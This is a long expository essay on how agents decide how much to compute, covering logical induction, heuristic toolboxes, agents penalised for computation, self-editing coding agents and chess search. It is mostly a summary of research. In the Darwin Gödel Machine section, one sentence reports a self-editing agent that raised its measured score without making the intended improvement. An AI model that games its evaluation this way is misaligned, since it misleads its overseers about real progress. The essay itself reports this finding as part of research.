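Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the machine a stronger system that assumes T's proofs are sound. The machine can then approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor lacks the assumption and faces the same obstacle. A machine that started with ten such assumptions, stacked, could approve ten successions, each to a weaker system than the last.

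The obstacle arises for changes whose value depends on what the new version will later prove, probably including a thorough redesign of how the agent makes decisions. The courier might still prove that a faster way of sorting its street list is worth installing, if the change does not alter its later reasoning.

### Logical induction

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of such agents, replied to nostalgebraist by dividing the boundary into floors and ceilings. Floors are foundations, such as the axioms an agent reasons from, and the obstacles to examining them, such as the Löbian obstacle, resemble logical paradoxes. Ceilings are the fast heuristics an agent uses without first considering which direction to think in. In AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, the ceilings are neural networks that quickly suggest moves and evaluate positions, and the program can easily update them from the results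 of its slower search. Its floor is the model of the game that makes the search possible. In Demski's view, an agent can adjust its ceilings fairly safely, but changing a floor is more dangerous because so much depends on it.

Demski says the regress has an answer in principle for ceilings. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, with prices set so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. One program may bet according to a heuristic, another according to how well that heuristic has done, and a third according to how well such track records predict anything. They all trade in the same market, so the agent doesn't need a separate analysis for each level.

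Logical induction's guarantee applies in the long run and allows large errors in the meantime. The method is also far too slow to use, and Demski admits that the predator would eat an agent that relied on it. Logical induction also concerns what to believe, so an agent would need another method to decide how much time to spend improving its beliefs.

nostalgebraist accepted the distinction but wanted a different kind of theory. For an agent that has to act quickly, being able to assess fast heuristics is less useful than being able to assess them fast. On this view, a theory of good ceilings has to yield rules that the agent can run in the time available, and a correct but impractically slow version would fail at the very thing the theory is for. Logical induction shows that an endless series of levels isn't logically necessary. It gives the courier no help in deciding whether to spend another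 hour searching.

### Choosing from a short list

An agent can choose a procedure more easily if it gives itself fewer to choose from. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) note that optimal metareasoning is "notoriously intractable", yet people adapt how much they think. They suggest that people might choose only among a small, fixed set of systems that perform different amounts of computation. Adding a system lets the agent fit its effort more closely to the situation, but makes it harder to decide which system to use.

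The courier's five stages of planning illustrate the trade-off, though the example is simpler than their models. Suppose each delivery now has a cost per stage of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 or 0.50, with equal probability. A courier with only one procedure has to run the same number of stages every time, while a courier with several can match the number to the cost but must work out which one to use. The table shows the best set of procedures of each size and its average value, leaving out the 0.1 for the rule. The last three columns deduct 0.01, 0.03 or 0.12 for each procedure beyond the first, to represent the effort of choosing.

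| Procedures | Stages of planning in each | Choosing is free | 0.01 each | 0.03 each | 0.12 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.770 | 8.770 | 8.770 | 8.770 |
| 2 | 0 and 3 | 8.868 | 8.858 | 8.838 | 8.748 |
| 3 | 0, 2 and 4 | 8.890 | 8.870 | 8.830 | 8.650 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 3 and 5 | 8.898 | 8.868 | 8.808 | 8.538 |

If there is no deduction for choosing, having more procedures is never worse, but the second provides most of the benefit. The best number of procedures is three with a deduction of 0.01 and two with a deduction of 0.03. With a deduction of 0.12 it is one, and the courier should use two stages of planning for every delivery. A courier whose costs never varied would also need only one procedure.

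Milli and her co-authors studied a single choice between two alternatives and a planning problem with uncertain outcomes. In both, the best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how costly it was to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) report that the best fast system does no deliberation under a plausible range of conditions. The courier's best pair also combines a rule that involves no planning with a procedure that has three stages of planning.

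Psychologists have long described human thinking as a combination of a fast "System 1" and a slow "System 2". Milli and colleagues suggest that a mind might have only these two because the benefit of a third might not outweigh the effort of choosing among three. Their calculations show when a two-system design would be best, but they are weaker evidence that the design evolved for this reason, since other histories could produce the same two systems.

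A short list of procedures makes it easier for a self-modifying agent to choose one at each decision, but the agent must first choose the list. Making the table required comparing every set of planning depths, with the probability of each cost already known. Six depths, from zero to five stages, make only 63 possible sets, but each additional depth roughly doubles the number.

### When good heuristics are hard to find

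Suppose the courier has 100 candidate rules and room to store 20. It could choose among about 5 × 10^20 sets. Checking them all at a billion sets a second would take about 17,000 years, though a shortcut might avoid most of that work.

Otworowska and colleagues, in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), and Rich and colleagues, in *Naturalism, Tractability and the Adaptive Toolbox* (2021), make the stronger argument. They examine the idea that people decide well by using a toolbox of simple heuristics that fits their environment. Defenders of this idea point out that each heuristic takes little computation to use. Otworowska, Rich and their colleagues ask how much computation it takes to get a suitable toolbox in the first place.

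Rich and colleagues define a toolbox as a set of heuristics and a way of selecting one in each situation. A toolbox fits the environment if it leads to a satisfactory action in a large enough share of situations. They show that finding such a toolbox is computationally intractable: no known method can solve every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists. The problem remains intractable even when the toolbox has to meet only a minimal standard, and none of the several plausible extra assumptions they try makes it tractable.

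The courier could look for an approximate answer by adding one rule at a time, each time taking the rule that handles the most kinds of delivery not yet covered. This method is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many kinds as the best set of the same size if the courier can always tell which of its rules is right. That simple guarantee doesn't apply here, because the courier also has to select a rule at each delivery, and it may use a new rule for deliveries that an old one handled correctly.

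These results concern the hardest cases. A particular city might have a pattern that makes good rules easy to find, such as a ring road that is nearly always faster. And an agent trying only to improve on its present procedure doesn't have to find a toolbox that meets any fixed standard. So the courier may still find its ring-road rule, but the objection does undermine any general expectation that a bounded agent can search its way to the best procedure for its resources, or to one guaranteed to come close.

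### Leaving the search to something else

A common reply is that evolution, training or a designer can find good procedures beforehand, so the agent only has to use them. The learned approximations to the value of a computation work this way, because most of the effort goes into training.

Lieder (2018) makes a similar case for people in *Beyond bounded rationality*. He argues that people gradually learn to predict how well each heuristic will work in a given situation and how long it will take, and choose accordingly. His experiments support this, and he concludes that evolution and learning together fit the mind to its environment and its limited resources. Learning this way still takes time and involves mistakes, but both are spread over many decisions that the person had to make anyway.

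The reply is convincing about who bears the burden of the search. A search that takes 50,000 units of computation makes no sense for one courier with 1,000 deliveries ahead, but if 1,000 couriers share the result, each one's share is only 50 units. Far more individuals share the results of evolution, over far longer periods.

The idea that evolution or training selects the agent's toolbox of decision procedures is less convincing as an answer to the intractability results, which apply regardless of what solves the problem. Evolution and training also have finite resources, so they can't guarantee a good toolbox in every environment any more than the agent can. They can still find good procedures in environments with helpful structure, or find them by chance in others, which would be enough to explain why people often decide well.

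The evidence about people fits this more modest view. When Lieder compared human choices with the best heuristics he could derive, he estimated that people's decision-making was on average at most 88% as resource-rational as it could be. He also built a computer tutor that gave people feedback on how they planned. Those who practised with it improved significantly more than those who practised without feedback, and the improvement lasted and carried over to harder problems in new settings. This suggests that people had not already been using the best available strategies.

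Lieder's program could work out good strategies because he had given it a mathematical description of the task and of the mind's limits. An agent that rewrites itself in unfamiliar circumstances may have no such description and nobody to provide one. It can start from the procedures it inherited, including its search procedure, but those suit the circumstances in which evolution or its designers developed them. If half the deliveries in a new city are hard, the courier has to notice this itself, and tracking its errors also takes resources.

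## What artificial agents do when computation has a price

A courier in a new city has to learn from its own errors when planning is worthwhile. Researchers have given artificial agents a similar problem. They let an agent control some of its own computing, penalize it for how much it uses, and observe what it learns to do.

### Choosing how often to decide

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Atari games. Their baseline was Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the screen, estimates the future reward from each possible action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The games run at 60 frames a second and DQN acts on every fifth frame, so it makes 12 decisions a second whether or not anything important is happening.

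The modified agent, Compute DQN, picks an action and also decides how long to repeat it, which can be one, two, four or eight of DQN's steps. It does almost no computing while it repeats an action. If it always chose the longest repeat, it would make only 1.5 decisions a second. The researchers subtract a fixed price c from its reward for each decision, so an action that lasts τ steps earns

(r₁ − c) + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ,

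where r₁, r₂ and so on are the game's rewards and γ is the discount factor. The agent pays c once, however long the action lasts. A long repeat therefore saves computation, but the agent can't react to anything that happens in the meantime.

Both agents trained for 40 million decisions per game, and the researchers repeated each run ten times. Compute DQN scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games. Its largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack. It averaged 3.6 decisions a second, less than a third of DQN's rate.

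The higher scores are not clear evidence that weighing costs made the agents better players. Compute DQN had more experience to learn from, because 40 million decisions cover more than three times as much play at 3.6 decisions a second as at 12. Orenstein and colleagues add that repeating actions may help an agent explore and work out which action earned a reward.

The evidence that the agents economised is stronger, because they responded to the price. In a shorter experiment on three games, the researchers trained separate agents at prices ranging from a tenth of the usual price to ten times the usual price. The agents decided less often as the price rose, and at very low prices they came close to DQN's 12 decisions a second. High prices also lowered scores in Breakout and Asterix but barely changed them in Pong.

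The agent saved computation when a new decision would have made little difference. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting the ball back. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and the paddle shrank, and less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks. In Asterix, where objects to collect arrive in waves, most of the savings came between waves.

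How often the agents made decisions also changed as they learned. In Breakout, the decision rate halved within the first million decisions, because a poor player gains little by deciding often. It rose again as the agent became skilled enough for good timing to earn points. In Pong, the rate fell only after the agent was playing well. Practice can therefore either increase or reduce the amount of computation worth doing.

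These agents learned how often to use a network but not how far to plan. DQN doesn't model the consequences of its actions, and each decision took about as much computing as before. The researchers counted decisions but did not measure energy or running time.

### Charging a language model for its reasoning

Language models offer a closer parallel to deliberation. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation to produce. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only as much as was useful, with a reward based on the value of computation (VOC):

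reward = log P(correct answer | question, reasoning) − log P(correct answer | question) − k × (number of reasoning tokens).

P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and k is the penalty per token. If reasoning raises P from 0.2 to 0.8, the natural logarithm of P rises by about 1.39. With an illustrative k of 0.01, a chain of 100 tokens has a reward of 0.39, while a chain of 200 tokens that raises P by the same amount has a reward of −0.61.

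The training works as follows:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
2. The program scores each chain and keeps those that beat the average for that question. It can also discard chains that lead to a wrong answer.
3. It trains the original model to imitate the chains it kept.
4. It repeats the process with the newly trained model, for five rounds in all.

The researchers compared this method with prompting the model to reason, and with STaR, which also trains a model on its own reasoning but selects reasoning chains only by whether the answer is right. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

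| Model | Method | Accuracy score | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Prompting | 34.8 | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| | Priced reasoning | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompting | 56.4 | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| | Priced reasoning | 63.5 | 146 |

Penalizing computation shortened reasoning by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one, compared with STaR. The accuracy gains over STaR are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter reasoning hurt accuracy.

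A model could use fewer tokens by shortening all its reasoning equally. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues separated easy questions, which a model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones, which it could not. All the methods produced shorter reasoning on the easy questions, but the difference was largest for the models trained with a penalty for computation. The smaller model's reasoning was up to 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones. This resembles the courier's selective use of its planner.

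The reward differs from the VOC in an important way, because the training program calculates it after the model has written its reasoning, using the correct answer. An agent estimates the VOC before it computes, when it doesn't know the result. When the trained model gets a new question, it has neither the answer nor the formula. It relies on a heuristic that training has in effect compiled from metareasoning, a tendency to write more for some questions than for others.

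### Judging whether another step is worthwhile

A language model can also reason explicitly about how much each extra step reduces its reward, if someone tells it the amount. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) first tests this with a simple puzzle. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the factor is 0.8 and the boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of containing the prize. Choosing the likeliest box immediately is worth 0.6 on average, while checking until the agent has located the prize is worth 0.736.

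A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best policy in 23% of 100 such puzzles when it wasn't given the probabilities, and in 94% when it was. Part of this improvement was inevitable, since the best policy depends on the probabilities. But the model also needed to write out its reasoning. When it had the probabilities but couldn't do so, it followed the best policy only 20% of the time.

In practice the agent has to estimate the probabilities. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or after looking up a document. Each lookup multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to other questions reduced this gap to about 3 points. The model's average reward was 0.283 when it used its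 own judgement and 0.293 when it also received the corrected estimates. Always looking up the answer gave an average reward of 0.213, and never looking it up gave 0.226.

In another experiment, a model wrote code to read data files whose format it didn't know. It could run tests to find out details of the format, or try its code straight away. After training with a reward that penalized tests and code runs, it always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty for running code was relatively small. When the researchers also supplied estimates of each file's format, based on its name, the trained model varied its approach with the penalties. Its average reward rose modestly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

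These prices applied to lookups, tests and code runs, but not to the model's reasoning about whether to use them. The results therefore don't show whether that reasoning would have been worth its cost.

An agent also needs to know how much more computing a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, could estimate this. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions that required searching, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded each model attempting a task without a budget. They then replayed the attempt and, after each step, asked the model either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare that it could not finish within a set budget.

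Success at the tasks correlated only weakly with the quality of these estimates, at about 0.35. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 76%, but its ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71% of the time, and its ranges contained the true cost 37% of the time. On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

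An agent that underestimates how much computation it needs to finish will overestimate the value of continuing. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if each attempt stopped as soon as the model predicted that finishing was impossible. Depending on the model, this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask for an estimate after every step.

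Training improved some of these judgements more than others. A small model's accuracy in predicting whether it could finish a box-pushing puzzle rose from about 26% to 90% when it learned from examples. Even after further training with rewards, its predicted ranges for the computation needed contained the true amount only 47% of the time. A model may therefore learn when to give up long before it can accurately estimate how much computation a task will take.

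### Where the price comes from

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose to penalise computation and set the size of the penalty. The experiments are good tests of whether agents can learn to use less computation. However, they are poor tests of Omohundro's claim that agents will economise whatever their goal, because rewarding an agent for using less computation makes saving it part of the agent's goal.

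Orenstein and colleagues describe a case where the price of computing would come from the task itself. A controller turns a solar panel to follow the sun, and its goal is to send as much energy as possible to the grid. Its computing uses some of that energy, so it has a reason to compute less even though the goal doesn't mention computing. In the Atari games, the researchers instead set the price from the baseline's average reward in each game, and the games would have gone equally well without it.

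After training, an agent that was penalized for computing also behaves differently from one that has its own preference for saving computation. Suppose an employer trains the courier by deducting 2 from its reward each time it uses its planner. The courier may learn to plan only on hard deliveries. If the deduction falls to 0.1 after training ends, the courier will keep its old habit, because its procedure doesn't depend on the size of the deduction. A courier that valued the computing time for its own purposes would have a reason to notice the change and plan more often, and to look for savings that its training never covered, such as a faster way to sort its street list.

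The two couriers may behave alike during training, but they differ when the price changes or a new way to save appears. Ding and colleagues' model adjusted to prices given in its instructions without further training, so it was doing more than following a fixed habit. But the instructions also stated that costs would reduce its reward.

### Editing oneself under a price

Some recent systems can edit the program that controls them, which brings them closer to the self-modifying agents of the theory. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent from a language model and a program that contains the model's instructions and tools and decides when to call the model. The agent can rewrite this program but not the model.

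In each round, the best version so far examines the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and edits the code. The researchers' system then tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. It ranks versions by

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds),

where score is the share of the task achieved, from 0 to 1. Cost and time are per problem, and any cost above $10 counts as $10. The system stops an attempt after 300 seconds and halves its utility. The objective therefore puts an explicit price on computing. A percentage point of score is worth the same as $0.20 or six seconds per problem.

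The researchers ran 15 rounds for about $7,000 in total. The table gives results for selected versions. The repair score is the share solved of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The other columns are averages over all the tasks.

| Version | Repair score | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | $1.91 | 130 s | 240,000 |
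| 12 | 44% | $1.58 | 104 s | 260,000 |
| 14 | 53% | $2.20 | 117 s | 250,000 |
| 15 | 51% | $1.70 | 115 s | 300,000 |

Between the original and version 15, cost fell by 11% and time by 12%, while token use, which the objective did not count directly, rose by 25%. Costs varied a good deal from version to version, and this was a single run, so the changes in cost are weaker evidence than the rise in the repair score.

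Most of the gain in utility came from better scores. If the four kinds of task in the run have equal weight and we ignore the penalty for running out of time, the score contributed about 0.068 to the improvement, time 0.013 and cost 0.005. But these contributions are not independent, since an agent that works faster finishes more tasks before the time limit. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from features that made editing faster and reduced costs.

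The original agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. It soon gave itself tools that changed only the relevant lines. In the ninth round it added a tool that analyses the structure of the code to find where a name is defined, so the language model had less searching to do. These edits mostly removed waste. The agent kept its language model and could still deliberate about each task.

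In a separate run on difficult mathematics and science questions, the agent found little to improve. A strong reasoning model was already answering most of the questions, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's additions interrupted that model's reasoning.

### Writing code to act in the model's place

An agent could save more by not calling its language model at all. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs for text-based games. In their main experiments, the program only checked whether the model's moves were legal. In a more extreme version, which is a form of compilation, the stored program chose every move, so playing the game took no calls to the model.

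The model improved each program over many rounds, using reports of illegal moves and, in the extreme version, the rewards the program earned. A search procedure chose which draft to revise next, balancing drafts that had done well against less explored ones. For 16 one-player games, the complete programs took an average of about 89 rounds.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
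| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs did much better than the model that wrote them, but only slightly better overall than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better than the programs in five games, worse in three and equally well in eight.

The difference in running costs was much larger. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640 for 240 matches, or roughly $2.70 a match. If a program cost $50 to write, it would pay for itself after replacing GPT-5.2 in 19 matches.

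A program that replaces a language model may still deliberate, for example by working through possible moves in a puzzle, while using far less computation than a model that reasons in words. Lou and colleagues did not try complete programs for two-player games, where a good player often has to search through the opponent's possible replies. To search, the program would also have needed a model of the game, which is hard to write for text games. The successful cases are therefore ones where a fairly simple program was enough.

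The experiment shows that an agent can write a replacement for itself that uses less computation, but not that an agent would choose to. The researchers decided that the program should act without the model, and the search rewarded legal moves and success in the game but not using less computation. The model also remained available to write another program if the game changed.

### Editing oneself without a price

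The Darwin Gödel Machine shows what a self-editing agent may do when its objective leaves out cost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks. Their system began with one coding agent, built around a fixed language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeated four steps:

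1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

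The archive lets the system return to an agent that scored poorly but introduced a useful change. Two of the final agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the edits, improved less.

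The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. This suggests that the edits did more than exploit the quirks of one model. However, Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which an agent raised its measured score without making the intended improvement.

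Some of the edits increased computing per task. The agent began to attempt a problem several times and then call a language model again to choose the best attempt. These changes make sense for a system that selects agents by score and number of offspring, with no deduction for computing. The search also took a lot of computing, with one run lasting about two weeks.

In *SWE-NFI* (2026), however, coding agents that used more computation did not consistently get better results. The paper compared agents on improving existing programs without changing what the programs do. Their average use per run of the benchmark ranged from about 327,000 to 50.7 million tokens, and the agent that used the fewest made no successful improvements. A search that selects only for high scores can therefore keep features that use a lot of computation for little benefit.

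Later systems can change more of themselves or judge changes differently. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that can also edit its own procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to the full value of a lasting change, which includes the effects of later changes it leads to.

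None of these experiments clearly shows an agent economising on computation without being told to. In the nearest case, the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced a tool that always displayed whole files with one that could show only selected lines. It also improved how it managed its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. These changes fit Omohundro's argument because, although the objective didn't reward saving space, an agent that fills its context window with irrelevant code may solve fewer problems.

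It is still weak evidence for a general tendency. Human programmers commonly build such tools, so the language model may have copied a familiar design. The same system also adopted repeated attempts, which use more computation, and it selected both kinds of change because they raised scores. A better test would give an agent a goal that doesn't mention computing, as with the solar panel, and make its computing use up something it needs to reach that goal. If the agent could edit itself, researchers could see whether it chose to compute less, and whether it stopped doing so when computing no longer used up that resource.

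## How much accuracy cheaper procedures lose

An agent that computes less usually makes more mistakes. The increase depends on how much it was computing before, because the first few steps of thinking tend to improve a decision more than later steps do. For example, each of the courier's planning stages improves the plan less than the stage before.

An agent should stop thinking once the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Some errors that more thinking would have removed usually remain at that point, so an agent that never makes an avoidable error is probably thinking too much.

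### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this trade-off to explain why people think as they do. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one with the highest

E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where u(result) is the utility of the decision or belief that the heuristic produces, and the cost covers the time and mental resources it ties up. A researcher looks for this heuristic in five steps:

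1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Propose what kinds of computation the mind could use to approximate that solution, and what they cost.
3. Work out which of the possible procedures strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, then repeat the analysis or stop.

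Icard describes a resource-rational model of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In the classic experiment, people saw a roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates leaned towards the number they had seen. The model assumes that people start from that number and make small random adjustments, keeping those that seem more plausible. Each adjustment takes time, so it is best to stop after a few, even though the estimate is still too close to the starting number. The model correctly predicts that the bias is larger for extreme starting numbers and smaller for people who know the subject well.

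The best procedure is sometimes slow. Lieder and Griffiths point out that someone who values new knowledge above everything else could rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics.

### Deciding on one sample

Statisticians often approximate a probability distribution by drawing hundreds or thousands of random samples from it. People seem to use far fewer. In one study, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to ideal, but individual answers were scattered as if each person had imagined only one or a few cakes. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) shows that using so few samples can be a good way to decide.

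Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Given everything the driver knows, the likelier option has probability p of being the faster one. A sample consists of imagining one possible state of the traffic, drawn according to its probability. The driver draws k samples and takes the route that was faster in most of them. If q is the chance that this is the likelier route, the driver chooses correctly with probability

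q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p).

With one sample, q is equal to p. If p is 0.8, the driver is right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who always takes the likelier route. Vul and colleagues then average over problems in which every p from 0.5 to 1 is equally common. For odd k, the average accuracy works out at

3/4 − 1 / [4(k + 2)].

Unlimited sampling would achieve 75%, and guessing achieves 50%. The first sample raises accuracy to 66.7%, which is two thirds of the possible improvement.

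Taking more samples per decision also leaves time for fewer decisions. Vul and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample, at least in laboratory tasks. The table is based on assumed times of 3 seconds per action and 0.3 seconds per sample.

| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Decisions per hour | Right per hour | Right minus wrong per hour |
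|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 1,091 | 727 | 364 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 923 | 646 | 369 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 800 | 571 | 343 |
| 21 | 73.9% | 387 | 286 | 185 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, one sample per decision is best. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, three samples are very slightly better than one. Someone who draws 21 samples makes the most accurate decisions in the table but gets fewer than half as many right per hour as someone who guesses.

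Vul and colleagues get similar results for agents that stop sampling as soon as the evidence favors one option strongly enough, and for choices among up to 32 options. More options make extra samples more useful, but one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times.

The best number of samples rises if several decisions can share them. In the example without a penalty, it goes from one to five if ten similar decisions use the same set. For the same reason, a rule that an agent will use thousands of times deserves more thought than any single decision. But if the shared samples are misleading, all ten decisions may go wrong together.

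### Whether the costs can explain anything

A model of this kind could fit almost any behaviour if the researcher were free to choose the penalties for time and errors. With no penalty for errors, one sample is best as long as acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as sampling. (Vul and colleagues put the lower limit at 2.) If acting took 1,000 times as long, the best number would be 17. So a researcher who found people using 17 samples could call that optimal by assuming that they sample faster.

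Icard's general version of the objection is that every behaviour is optimal under some analysis. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume a limit on time in one study, on memory in another and on attention in a third. They fear this will lead to "just-so" stories, and propose always using the same limit, on how much information the mind can carry.

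Lieder and Griffiths reply that the method already guards against this by requiring researchers to support their assumed limits with evidence or test them. They reject the single limit because storing information is different from computing with it. They accept that identifying the mind's real limits is a critical bottleneck. Icard adds that an analysis is informative when its assumptions are independently plausible and its predictions are specific. He thinks resource-rational models are, at least in principle, easier to falsify than models that ignore the mind's limits, because brain research could show that an assumed limit doesn't exist.

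The reply sets the right standard, but *One and Done?* only partly meets it. Vul and colleagues admit that their estimate of sampling time is speculative. Their prediction that people will use more samples when more is at stake is a better test, because it doesn't depend on the exact time. Across 25 earlier studies, they found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples people seemed to use. However, they calculated both quantities partly from the same probabilities, which could account for some of the correlation. The prediction also assumes that the agent's time has a value outside the task. Otherwise, if every answer in the table were worth ten times as much, the time saved would also be worth ten times as much, and the best number of samples would stay the same.

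### Taking search away from a chess program

Researchers can measure this loss more directly in chess programs, because they can turn off a program's search and leave the rest intact. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves. Each has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. Their search uses both networks to explore possible continuations.

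In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared these programs with and without search. They also trained a new network to predict the move evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches. To produce the training data, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The ratings come from a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games.

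| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Network trained on Stockfish | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

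Without search, each program loses more than 400 rating points even when it uses its better network. Under the usual rating formula, a player 400 points ahead should take about 91% of the points in a match. The new network falls short of its teacher by a similar amount, 412 points. The loss looks much smaller on puzzles, where the network solves 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%, because a chess game consists of dozens of decisions and one bad move can lose it.

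Leela's value network without search is almost as strong as AlphaZero with search. A good heuristic can therefore nearly match deliberation that relies on a weaker heuristic. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the two programs also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

A larger network might recover some of the loss. Increasing the imitating network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and doubling it to 270 million added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further growth would close the gap. They report that networks the Leela team designed for chess play better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation.

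Removing search doesn't always save computation. Ruoss and colleagues call their networks impractically slow and expect them to do badly in tournaments that limit computing. Producing the training data also took about 8,864 days of Stockfish computation. At roughly 1.5 seconds per position, the network would have to replace more than 500 million Stockfish searches to make up for that, even if running the network took no computation.

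### Exchanging search for training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that agents with more training needed less search to play equally well.

Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training, and was surprised that training could replace it so easily. He attributes the difference in compute to the fact that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet.

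The best mix of training and search therefore depends on how many decisions lie ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's playing strength depends only on the product of its training computation T and its search computation per move s. For a given playing strength, its total computation over N moves, T + N·s, is lowest when T = N·s, so the agent should use as much computation for training as for all its searches together. If it expected 10,000 times as many moves, it should train 100 times as much and search a hundredth as much on each move.

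Later work supports some of these findings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago rises predictably with training computation, as it does in Hex. In Hex, each tenfold increase in that computation adds the same number of rating points. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a new curve to some of Jones's data on agents that trained with the same amount of search and differed only in how much they used in play. The curve accurately predicted strength at amounts of search outside the range used to fit it. An agent might use such a curve to estimate how much it would gain from more search. However, these are all board games with exact rules, and Jones warned that some of his findings might apply only to Hex.

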